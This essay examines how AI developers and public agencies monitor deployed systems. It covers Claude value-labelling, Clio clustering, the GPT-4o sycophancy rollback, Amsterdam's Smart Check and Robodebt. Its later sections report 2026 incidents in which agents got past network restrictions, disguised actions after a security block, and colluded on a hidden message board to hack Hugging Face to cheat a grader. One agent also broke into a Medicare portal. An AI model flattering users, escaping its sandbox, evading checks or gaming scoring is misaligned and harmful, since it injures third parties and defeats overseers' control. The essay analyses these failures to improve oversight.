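Anthropic then used the same approach to study values directly in *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025). The researchers began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the reply required judgment rather than mainly facts. A Claude model then named the values each reply expressed, using one to four words for each. For example, it might list "personal agency" if Claude advised an unhappy employee to reshape her job.

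The researchers listed 3,307 values and sorted them into five groups. Practical and epistemic values, such as efficiency and logical coherence, made up more than half of all mentions. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23 per cent of the conversations and "professionalism" in almost as many. Other values depended on the task. For example, "healthy boundaries" was unusually common in relationship advice. In about 43 per cent of conversations, Claude supported the values that users expressed. It strongly resisted them in 3 per cent, mostly when someone wanted harmful or unethical content.

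The open-ended list also contained a few values that nobody at Anthropic wanted, including "dominance" and "amorality", which a questionnaire with ten approved values could not have recorded. Most of these occurred in about one conversation in 10,000. Huang and colleagues thought some of them came from users who had got around Claude's training, and referred them to the company's safety teams.

Six people checked the method on 80 conversations, and the model's labels for Claude's values matched human judgment in 98.8 per cent of cases. This figure is less reassuring than it seems, because the reviewers saw the model's answer and judged whether it covered the values they would have named. It is easier to accept a reasonable list than to produce the same one independently. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test how far reviewers agreed with one another. Some cases were also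 unclear in principle. If Claude writes a prayer at a user's request, the text expresses religious devotion, but it is hard to call that devotion Claude's value.

The study's larger limitation is that it doesn't measure value consequences, which are effects on people. Huang and colleagues count a value when it appears to influence a reply. A user advised to set healthy boundaries may do nothing, or may use the phrase to bully her sister. Claude also repeated users' own values back to them in about a fifth of the replies that supported those values. The researchers leave open whether this was appropriate responsiveness or flattery, and finding out would require studying the users.

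In both projects, a developer's model classifies conversations with that developer's models. Huang and colleagues warn that Claude may be predisposed to find helpfulness, since its training emphasised it, but add that Claude may understand the principles behind its replies better than another model would. Both could be true, but the risk seems greater for values than for topics. If training has taught a model that a certain kind of flattery is kindness, it will write the flattery and may then label it "empathy". Another company's model could serve as a check, since it would probably make somewhat different mistakes, and people could label a random sample without first seeing the model's labels. The developer also decides which results to publish, and outsiders who can't see the conversations have little way to check them.

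### Finding a value that nobody listed

To find out whether the selector has damaged something other than fairness, an organisation needs evidence that hasn't been sorted into categories beforehand. Adding more fairness indicators won't reveal such damage.

Open-ended clustering tools such as Clio group similar conversations without a list of expected harms, so they can reveal patterns nobody thought to look for. Anthropic ran Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's American elections, because its staff knew they could not anticipate every misuse. Somebody still has to choose the attribute by which to group conversations. If the software groups them by task, requests for help with a difficult letter go together, whether the writer is confident or desperate. Grouping the same conversations by what users seem worried about could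 produce very different groups. A person then has to examine the groups and recognize which ones matter.

Interviews can reveal a problem that happens too rarely, or too far from the software, to form a group. The woman with four employers and a sick child, who found no box to explain her year, might tell an interviewer that the letter was polite and the sum correct, but that she was upset at having no way to be heard. The department's fairness indicators would not detect this. She may be describing a value, the chance to give one's own account to an authority, that the department had protected for decades without noticing because the old paper form had a box for it.

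A complaint form can collect the same information if it has a space for free text, where the woman can explain. If it only offers a menu with "wrong amount", "late letter" and "other", she ticks "other" and the department doesn't learn what her complaint was. Staff can't read 100,000 explanations, but at Clio's prices, clustering could sort them into groups for the cost of a meal for two. Staff could then read some from each group, and should also read some that didn't fit any group.

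Umbrello and van de Poel note that what stakeholders value may lack ethical importance, so not every complaint reveals a value that deserves protection. A man who complains that the selector found his hidden account describes a real effect on his interests, but the department need not design for it. Somebody has to make this judgment and give reasons for it. If the department accepts the woman's complaint, being heard becomes a new value at the top of a hierarchy. A norm might be that nobody has to pay before giving an explanation. The requirement would be a free-text box that an official must read, and an indicator could be the share of decisions that officials change after reading an explanation.

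### The privacy cost

Monitoring can also damage values, especially privacy. People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and marriages, and a developer that analyses these conversations learns things that users may never have meant to share with a company. Tamkin and colleagues treat this as the main ethical problem with Clio. They respond that staff don't have to read millions of private conversations, that the published results describe only groups of conversations, and that the tool does not support analysis by geography. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, no group description contained private information. They also argue that the methods behind Clio are already widespread, and that disclosing the tool lets the public judge it.

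These protections have limits. Because Clio writes its descriptions in ordinary language, Tamkin and colleagues could not easily apply the formal privacy guarantees used for statistical tables, so they rely on tests. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), an outside study, extracted invented medical histories from a version of Clio's pipeline and found that the model checking for private information missed serious leaks. A description can also expose a community without identifying any of its members, for example by reporting that speakers of a certain language often ask how to hide income.

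In safety investigations, unlike in its research, Anthropic drops the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Anthropic needs to identify accounts to ban a spam network, for example. For users whose conversations enter such an investigation, privacy depends much more on rules about who may look than on the design of the software.

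Privacy and fairness conflict most directly over small groups. If Clio discards every group with fewer than fifty conversations, it protects forty speakers of a minority language from exposure, but it also hides the fact that the assistant gave all forty the same bad advice. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between privacy and detail. The tax department faces a similar conflict because it deleted the ethnic data it needs to check for bias. A separate body, such as a national statistics office, could hold the sensitive data. The department would send it a list of the selected taxpayers and receive only counts for each group. This works well for large groups, but for a group of twelve, the count itself might reveal who got a letter.

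The benefit has to be specific enough to justify the intrusion. It is easy to defend keeping the ethnic breakdown of letters to detect bias, but hard to defend keeping every draft that every clerk has typed in case it proves useful. People will also be tempted to use a log for other purposes. Once the department records how each civil servant responds to each suggestion, a manager may start to rank them by how often they disagree with the software. The civil servants will soon learn to agree, so the record will have helped to cause the loss of independent judgment it was meant to reveal.

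## What have trials and early use revealed about assistants and public-service systems?

The tax-fraud selector is hypothetical, but organisations have released real systems that damaged the values they were supposed to respect. Three of the best-documented examples are an update to ChatGPT, a model for screening welfare applications in Amsterdam, and an Australian scheme for collecting welfare debts. Each organisation went ahead even though somebody had doubts beforehand.

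### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT, and the new version agreed with people far too readily. Researchers call this behaviour *sycophancy*, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as tailoring replies to win approval instead of making them better. The model flattered users and, more seriously, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, as OpenAI later acknowledged.

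OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, explains that the company wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive and effective, and had designed it to be useful, supportive and respectful of different values. The Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, already explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

The trouble began in training, where OpenAI has a model write replies to many prompts, scores the replies with several *reward signals*, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Separate signals may measure whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it. The model's behaviour depends on how much weight each signal has. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies.

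A hypothetical example shows why a new signal can change behaviour abruptly. Suppose a candid reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal makes up a fifth of the total, the candid reply scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If it makes up two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8. The switch happens once the thumbs signal makes up more than a third of the total, even though nobody has decided to reward flattery.

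OpenAI's longer second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), says the update combined several changes, including the feedback signal, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

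The update then went through the usual checks:

- *Offline evaluations*, which run the model on fixed sets of test questions, generally looked good.
- *Safety evaluations* could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users.
- In an *A/B test*, a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it.
- *Expert testers* spent time talking to the model, and some of them said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

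The testers did not name sycophancy, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style. OpenAI's release process did not include a sycophancy evaluation, although the company had been discussing the risk for a while and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. OpenAI therefore had to choose between favourable numbers and the testers' vague unease, and it has since said that going with the numbers was the wrong decision.

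A larger A/B test would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer, because the failure pleased the raters and so counted as a success. Calculations of how many conversations to observe assume that somebody will recognise a failure when it occurs, which did not happen here. OpenAI needed a different measurement, such as how often the model told users they were right when they were plainly wrong.

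OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. It watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday the company could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions given to the model before a user's message), which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

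People outside OpenAI also noticed the problem. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it supplied. The programmer Simon Willison wrote on 30 April that several journalists had already contacted him about the problem, and he thought the existence of OpenAI's public explanation was more notable than its contents (Willison, 2025). Public complaints and internal monitoring overlapped so closely that outsiders cannot tell which contributed more to the rollback. Microsoft had acted even faster in March 2016, when it took its Twitter bot Tay offline within a day of launch.

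Five days is quick, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The rollback came too late for anyone who had already acted on a flattering answer, and OpenAI published no estimate of how many had. It had expected the update to be subtle, and had not announced it in advance or warned anyone to look out for a change.

OpenAI then changed its release process. It promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It began adding sycophancy evaluations, planned an "alpha" phase for some releases in which volunteers try a model and comment on it, and promised to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. It also admitted that it had paid little attention to the use of ChatGPT for deeply personal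 advice, which had become far more common within a year. Flattery matters much more in such advice, for example to someone deciding whether to leave her husband, than in help with a spreadsheet.

These changes address the actual failure, and the first is the most important. It doesn't specify how much unease among testers is enough to act on, though, and testers probably dislike something about most updates. The first account's promise to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction is less reassuring, because someone can be satisfied for years with an adviser who never contradicts him.

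### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam built a system very like the tax-fraud selector for welfare applications. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw investigated it together and published their findings in June 2025. The Pulitzer Center also carries MIT Technology Review's article, as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

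When somebody in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker looks for irregularities and may send the application to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit her home unannounced. An investigation can delay her payments, and more than half find nothing wrong. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening, hoping to investigate fewer people, find more faulty applications and avoid bias. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) adds that the main aim was to keep vulnerable people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

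Its officials had good reason to be careful. In 2019, news emerged that the Dutch tax authorities were using an algorithm to create risk profiles of parents who claimed childcare benefits. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years. Most were migrants or the children of migrants. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Smart Check used 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and the number of registered addresses, but excluded gender, nationality, age and postal code. The team chose an *explainable boosting machine*, a type of model that shows how each fact contributes to the score, and trained it on 3,400 past investigations. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project.

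The team then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the ones it selected, with no consequences for the applicants. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the model was 30 per cent more likely to select people wrongly if they lacked Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely if their nationality was non-Western. It also wrongly selected men more often than women. The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

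These figures depend on the city's choice to measure wrongly selected applicants as a share of *all* applicants in each group. In one set of figures for the original model, that share was 18 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 14 per cent for Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the gap was wider, with the model selecting 44 per cent of non-Dutch and 26 per cent of Dutch applicants.

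To correct the bias, the team reweighted the training data. In an invented example, 60 of 100 past cases involving people with a non-Western nationality deserved investigation, compared with 40 of 100 involving people with a Western one. If each non-Western case that deserved investigation counts as five sixths of a case, and each one that didn't counts as one and a quarter, the totals become 50 and 50. Swapping the two weights for the Western cases also gives 50 and 50. Nationality no longer predicts the outcome in the reweighted data, so facts that correlate with nationality are less useful to the model.

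In tests after the correction for nationality, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same chance of being wrongly selected. The model was also 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected that equal averages could hide unfairness to people who belonged to two groups at once, such as migrant women. In Lighthouse's data, full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly selected, and the correction widened that gap.

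In the spring and summer of 2023 the city ran a pilot on nearly 1,600 real applications, this time with real investigations. The bias returned, mostly in the opposite direction. The model was now more likely to wrongly select Dutch nationals, and 22 per cent more likely to wrongly select women than men. According to both news organisations, it also led to more investigations than before and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding faulty applications.

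The extra investigations are fairly easy to explain. The training data contained only cases that somebody had already suspected, and more than half of them had deserved investigation. In practice, caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. If that score was a true probability in data where half the cases were faulty, it corresponds to a probability of only about 9 per cent among ordinary applications, if 7 per cent of those are faulty. A higher threshold could have corrected this. Lighthouse had no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

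The bias may also have been partly chance, because 1,600 applications is not many for comparing several groups. Suppose half the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men. A rate 22 per cent higher for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide in about one in six such pilots. If it wrongly flagged 30 per cent of the men, the numbers would be about 293 women and 240 men, and chance would hardly ever produce such a gap.

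The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, instead presents the final evaluation as fairly good news, with fewer false positives than under the old method and an inconclusive result on bias. The sources also disagree about the design. MIT Technology Review describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model, while Lighthouse says the model replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so nobody could compare the two on the same applications. Lighthouse's account of the bias is more convincing because it used figures broken down by group, though the city ran the tests for Lighthouse and could not fully reproduce some of the city's own earlier results. If Lighthouse is also right about the design, the city could have learned much more by leaving a random half of the applications with caseworkers.

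The team could not rule out discrimination and wanted about another year to refine the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council later endorsed his decision. He said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Amsterdam went back to relying on its caseworkers, whose bias it had measured but not corrected. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, complained that this was "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. A rollback is safe only if the earlier process was acceptable, and the city had evidence that it was not.

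### The people who did not want it

Before the first bias test, some of the people whom Smart Check would have examined had already rejected it. In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates. The team removed some variables in response, including age. But in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the experiment altogether because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so processing everybody's data in this way was disproportionate.

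The pilot tested whether the model selected the right people without discrimination, but the Participation Council questioned whether the city should score welfare applicants at all. Better bias figures could not have answered this objection, because even with a model that was perfectly fair between men and women, the city would be treating every applicant as a possible fraudster. De Zwart asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied.

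Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have agreed because the group had "too much emotion" about the benefits system. He may have been right that it would have refused, but strong feelings about a system can come from knowing it well. Caseworkers already examined every application, and someone who accepts that practice may wonder what a model adds. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime council member, said the group had always considered the existing process discriminatory too.

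Surveys suggest that her distrust is not unusual. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) summarises three surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Participants chose between waiting, for example eight weeks, for a human decision about benefits and getting a faster one from an AI system that wrongly rejected 5 to 30 per cent more claims. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of the AI system than other participants. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients would trust it, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. Telling people that they could appeal to a human administrator made little difference. Smart Check only selected people for investigation and rejected nobody, so the surveys don't measure opinion of it directly, but they suggest that officials who have never claimed benefits will misjudge what claimants would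 accept.

Before the pilot, the city had also told the public, in its national Algorithm Register entry *Researchworthiness*, that the model's advantages included fairer treatment on almost all sensitive characteristics and better selection than staff could manage. The entry now marks the model as "out of use" but still lists both advantages, so anyone who read only the register would not learn what the trial found.

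### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme applied simple rules and used no machine learning, so an opaque model can't explain its effects. It is still relevant to deploying AI because it went to full scale despite repeated warnings, and a royal commission, Australia's most powerful kind of public inquiry, later examined how that happened.

The government had a legitimate aim, recovering overpaid benefits, but its method was *income averaging*, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging assigns her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight, so she appears to have concealed that amount each fortnight for six months, and the system calculates a debt she doesn't owe. The calculation works only for people with steady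 earnings, and people on benefits often have irregular ones. In the preface to her report, reproduced in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), Commissioner Catherine Holmes called averaging without other evidence "patently unreliable".

The error was therefore predictable from the rule, and several officials saw problems in advance. The Department of Human Services set out the idea in a June 2014 minute, which identified no legal obstacle. The Department of Social Services then asked for legal advice and learned in November 2014 that income averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to the commission's findings as reported in LSJ, an Australian law journal. That same year, Tenille Collins, an assistant director at Human Services, had reservations because nobody had tested the proposal with policy, legal or outside stakeholders. A director, Jason Ryman, shared her concern but felt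 time pressure to push the proposal forward (Macdonald, 2023, *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*).

Robodebt began as a pilot in 2015, according to a summary of the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023). Starting small gave little protection. A pilot can reveal that letters go to wrong addresses or that people don't understand them. But if the organisation counts every calculated debt as real, a pilot that produces many false debts will look like a great success. No trial was needed to find out whether the method was lawful, because a lawyer had already answered that question in writing.

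Once the Robodebt scheme was running at scale, people who had received false debt notices knew that something was wrong, and by the end of 2016 public criticism was heavy. The government still kept averaging incomes until November 2019, and the Federal Court found the scheme unlawful. The broadcaster SBS reports that the scheme had recovered more than 750 million dollars from nearly 400,000 people. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), the government settled a class action in 2020 and decided to reduce to zero all debts based wholly or partly on averaging, and the prime minister, Scott Morrison, apologised that June. The inquiry found that the scheme had "made many people feel like criminals", a harm that a refund doesn't undo.

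The warnings failed for different reasons at different stages. SBS reports that at the start, Social Services did not pass on the legal advice it had asked for, and the department that rolled out the scheme never explicitly questioned averaging. The officials who had doubts were short of time, and some told the commission that they felt silenced. Several later left the public service.

Later, the warnings were public, but the outside bodies that received them did not stop the scheme. The commission examined lawyers, the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, the Commonwealth Ombudsman and the information commissioner's office as checks that "did not or could not" prevent the scheme from continuing. Schneider notes in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the tribunal had decided cases against income averaging while the scheme carried on. A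 successful appeal cancels one person's debt, but the department can use the same calculation on the next person unless someone makes it stop. In its response to the inquiry, the Australian Government accepted that institutional checks should have ended the scheme long before the court did.

### Comparing the cases

Amsterdam's trial worked in the sense that matters most here. The city had decided beforehand to measure bias and did so in real use on a limited number of people, and an official acted on the disappointing result. An earlier test had also found bias before anyone was at risk. The researcher Hilde Weerts says in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination* that people can only really determine discrimination once it has occurred. That is a little too pessimistic, because a test without consequences can find some of it, but it is true of the bias that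 appeared only in the pilot.

OpenAI and the Australian government also began with small trials, but neither trial measured the value at risk. OpenAI measured approval when it needed to measure honesty. In Australia the main question was legal, and a small trial was the wrong way to answer it.

The doubts that the organisations overruled also called for different responses. The lawyers' advice in Australia was specific and would have been decisive if correct, so officials should have established whether it was correct before sending any letters. The Participation Council's objection was a moral and political judgment that the city's elected representatives needed to debate, but they first heard of the project in the month the pilot was due to begin. OpenAI's testers had only a feeling, which was a poor reason to cancel a release but a good reason to investigate further. Someone could have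 spent a day giving both versions of the model a few hundred bad plans and counting how often each one praised them.

These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they can't show that organisations should always listen to the people who have doubts. Suppose a company releases thirty updates, three of them bad, and its testers feel uneasy about all three bad ones and nine of the good ones. Someone who studied only the failures would find that the testers were right every time, but across all thirty updates their unease was justified in only three cases out of twelve. Pausing for a day's extra tests after each warning would still cause little delay, while cancelling all twelve updates would mean losing nine good ones. OpenAI has not published such figures for its own testers.

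For the same reason, nobody can use these cases to estimate how often public algorithms are biased or how much harm trials prevent. Lighthouse acknowledges in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that earlier reporting, including its own, had covered the worst deployments. Amsterdam is a partial exception. The journalists asked for its documents in January 2023, before the pilot, when the city was confident that it had built a fair model, so they could not have chosen the case because it failed. But Amsterdam is only one city, and a quiet success there might have got less attention. The most useful successes are the least likely to be reported, because when a company withholds an update after its testers complain, it has no public incident to explain.

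## What have agents done outside their limits, and how soon was it noticed?

The flattering version of GPT-4o stayed within its limits. It produced text, as OpenAI intended, but the text was bad for people. An agent can also act outside its limits, because its tools can change files and machines. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their agents had done this. An organisation can halt such an agent in time only if someone notices what it is doing. In the two intrusions with the fullest public record, OpenAI recognised what had happened only after it was over.

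### A pause during internal use

The most encouraging case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). OpenAI had trained a general-purpose model to work by itself for very long periods, and at first allowed only limited, monitored use by its own staff. The model turned out to be much more persistent than earlier ones, and often kept trying when it met a barrier that would have made them stop and go back to the user.

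In one internal test, the model had to find a way to train a small language model in fewer steps. OpenAI told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's messaging service. But the public benchmark it was working on had instructions to submit results to GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model followed those instead. It spent an hour getting past the restrictions meant to keep it off the internet, then submitted its work. OpenAI soon closed the submission and could take the model out of use, but it could not undo the publication, because other entrants had already seen the method. The method was good, and six later record submissions cite it.

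In another case, the model searched for other systems' private solutions to the problem it had been set. A security check blocked it, so it disguised its next attempt and told the user plainly that it was doing so. OpenAI's existing controls judged one action at a time, so they could miss a series of steps that each looked acceptable but together led to something nobody would have approved.

OpenAI paused access and turned the incidents into new tests. It trained the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session until the user has looked at it. Then it restored limited access. This process is very close to the cycle that Floridi and colleagues recommend, and it worked while few people were using the model.

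The evidence for the new safeguards is weaker than the evidence for pausing access. OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved and reports, without giving figures, that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions. A monitor designed around known failures should do well on them. OpenAI rated everything the monitor missed as low severity, including an attempt by the model to get into other employees' machines without a good reason. It also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention since access resumed several weeks earlier.

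### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI published that statement on 20 July 2026. That day, its security staff found evidence that other agents, running in tests outside those monitored sessions, had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The statement could still be accurate, because a record of no incidents covers only the activity that was monitored.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company ran the test with reduced safeguards to find out what its models could do. The agents should have had no internet access and no contact with one another. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents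 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They ran code on 41 of its production machines, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private test data to a public page.

The agents were trying to cheat. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and most of those on the message board had already obtained the answer they needed illegitimately. They believed the scoring program would check how they had obtained it, and hoped to find out at Hugging Face how to deceive the program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check this, so the agents could have submitted their answers days earlier.

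OpenAI's technical report says that in late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. On 27 June a security alert led responders to the message board, and the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed testing on 7 July. Within about a day agents were back on the internet with a new message board, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

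OpenAI's next alert, on 19 July, concerned its own network, and staff began stopping the tests that day. On 20 July they connected the activity to the break-in at Hugging Face and told Hugging Face, which had already caught and contained the intrusion itself. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had announced this on 16 July without knowing whose agent was responsible, and that OpenAI's public admission came five days later.

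Detection was therefore only part of the problem. People at OpenAI had seen warning signs three times before the attack, but the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board that responders had found eight days earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to spot the signs and to act on them. OpenAI partly agrees, saying in its public summary that some early signals *should* have triggered an earlier response, but in its technical report only that they *could* have.

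OpenAI now requires staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This limit is not unduly strict, since the agents exchanged on average more than 250 messages and files every half hour during the attack period. It would probably have been short enough to prevent the first confirmed leak of Hugging Face's internal data, which came about three days after the agents returned to the internet.

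The rule's time limit also starts only when there is an alert. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitors' ability to find this kind of behaviour after studying the incident, so the claim is better evidence that they would catch a repeat of the Hugging Face attack than that they would catch an unfamiliar one.

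### The Medicare statistics portal

A month before the attack, on 18 June, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government server while doing ordinary research on public spending on medicine. It was running in an internal test without the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent was using a portal that publishes statistics from Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. When the portal blocked its access to some information, the agent got in anyway and read files that were not public. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

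Nobody noticed the hack at the time. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government is also investigating why its own systems failed to detect it. OpenAI found the hack after the Hugging Face attack prompted a review of billions of past runs. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August.

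OpenAI then took another month to tell the Australian government. On 10 September it emailed a public tip-off address at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament that November, says that staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent.

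OpenAI took about 54 days to learn of the access and another 30 to send the email. Better monitoring could shorten the first period, but the second depended on when OpenAI decided to write. During those 30 days, the agency couldn't repair a weakness it didn't know about, and somebody else might have found it. OpenAI also began releasing GPT-6 Astra in that period, so outsiders judging whether the release was wise lacked a relevant fact that the company had.

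First accounts of such incidents tend to need correcting. Marles said in September that the agents' contact with three other government sites, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared entirely normal. According to Information Age's later timeline, the agent tried and failed to get non-public medical data from that institute before it turned to Medicare.

### Discovery and disclosure

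On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests that dated back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems.

| Event | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others were told |
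|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model exceeds its limits in internal use | Before July 2026; OpenAI gives no exact dates | During monitored use | Public: 20 July |
| OpenAI's agents use an improvised message board | From 12 May | One team in late May; security responders on 27 June | Public: August |
| An OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | 11 or 12 August | Services Australia: 10 September; public: 24 September |
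| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face: 20 July; public: 21 July |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations | From April | By 30 July | Public: 30 July |

The first row is the only case in which the developer stopped the activity while it was still contained, and the only one in which OpenAI had planned the activity as a step in deployment and set up monitoring for it. The break-ins happened during tests, which organisations tend to see as something they do before taking a risk, but testing an agent that can reach the outside world is already a kind of deployment.

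### What delay does to a staged release

A promise to halt a system when something goes wrong offers little protection if the harm is complete before anyone looks. A biased tax selector harms people one letter at a time, so stopping it after eight weeks still spares everyone who would have received a letter in the ninth. The Medicare agent did all its damage in one morning, so halting it afterward could prevent only another incident. Protection against acts like that has to come from enforced limits or from a monitor that can interrupt the agent while it works.

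Delay also weakens the evidence for going on to the next step. On 1 August, for example, OpenAI's record with Australian government websites still appeared free of incidents. Suppose an agent completes 300,000 tasks, spread evenly over twelve weeks, and nobody reports an incident. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the incident rate is 1 in 100,000. But if an incident typically takes eight weeks to come to light, only the 100,000 tasks from the first four weeks are old enough to count, and the bound rises to about 1 in 33,000. A six-week trial would provide no evidence about such incidents.

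A gate should therefore count only use that is older than the usual delay in detection. Organisations can estimate that delay from past incidents, but the estimate leaves out incidents that nobody has found yet, which are likely to have the longest delays.

### People who never joined the trial

Starting with a small group of users limits harm when the harm falls on users. Hugging Face and Services Australia were not using the agents that broke into their machines. They were indirect stakeholders, a term from value sensitive design, and no choice of early users would have protected them.

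Property was the value most clearly at stake, since the agents took over machines and copied code that belonged to others. They also used a container belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, as a base for the attack. The attack affected privacy too, because the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face and used login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed. Anyone could have found those credentials, but their owners had not agreed to have their accounts used in an attack.

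Trust is harder to measure and probably slower to repair. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew the source. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Anthony Albanese, the Australian prime minister, was less forgiving, and complained more about the late notice than about the files. The victims also did some of the work of monitoring OpenAI's agents. Hugging Face's staff discovered and stopped the attack, and Australia set up a taskforce.

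### Ten runs out of 122

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by agents in 122 test runs. They were concentrated in 10 of the runs, or about 8 per cent. Allowing only for chance, the rate for that test could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 14 per cent. The figure isn't an estimate of how often agents do such things in ordinary use.

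A test with safeguards off is meant to reveal what a model can do, and it differs from daily use in several ways. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI estimated the effect of one difference, the instructions and surrounding software used in its public products. In preliminary experiments, running a model with these could reduce its tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. Nobody has shown that the same factor applies to the UK result, but if it did, 8 per cent would become roughly 1 run in 1,200, which is still about 800 runs in every million.

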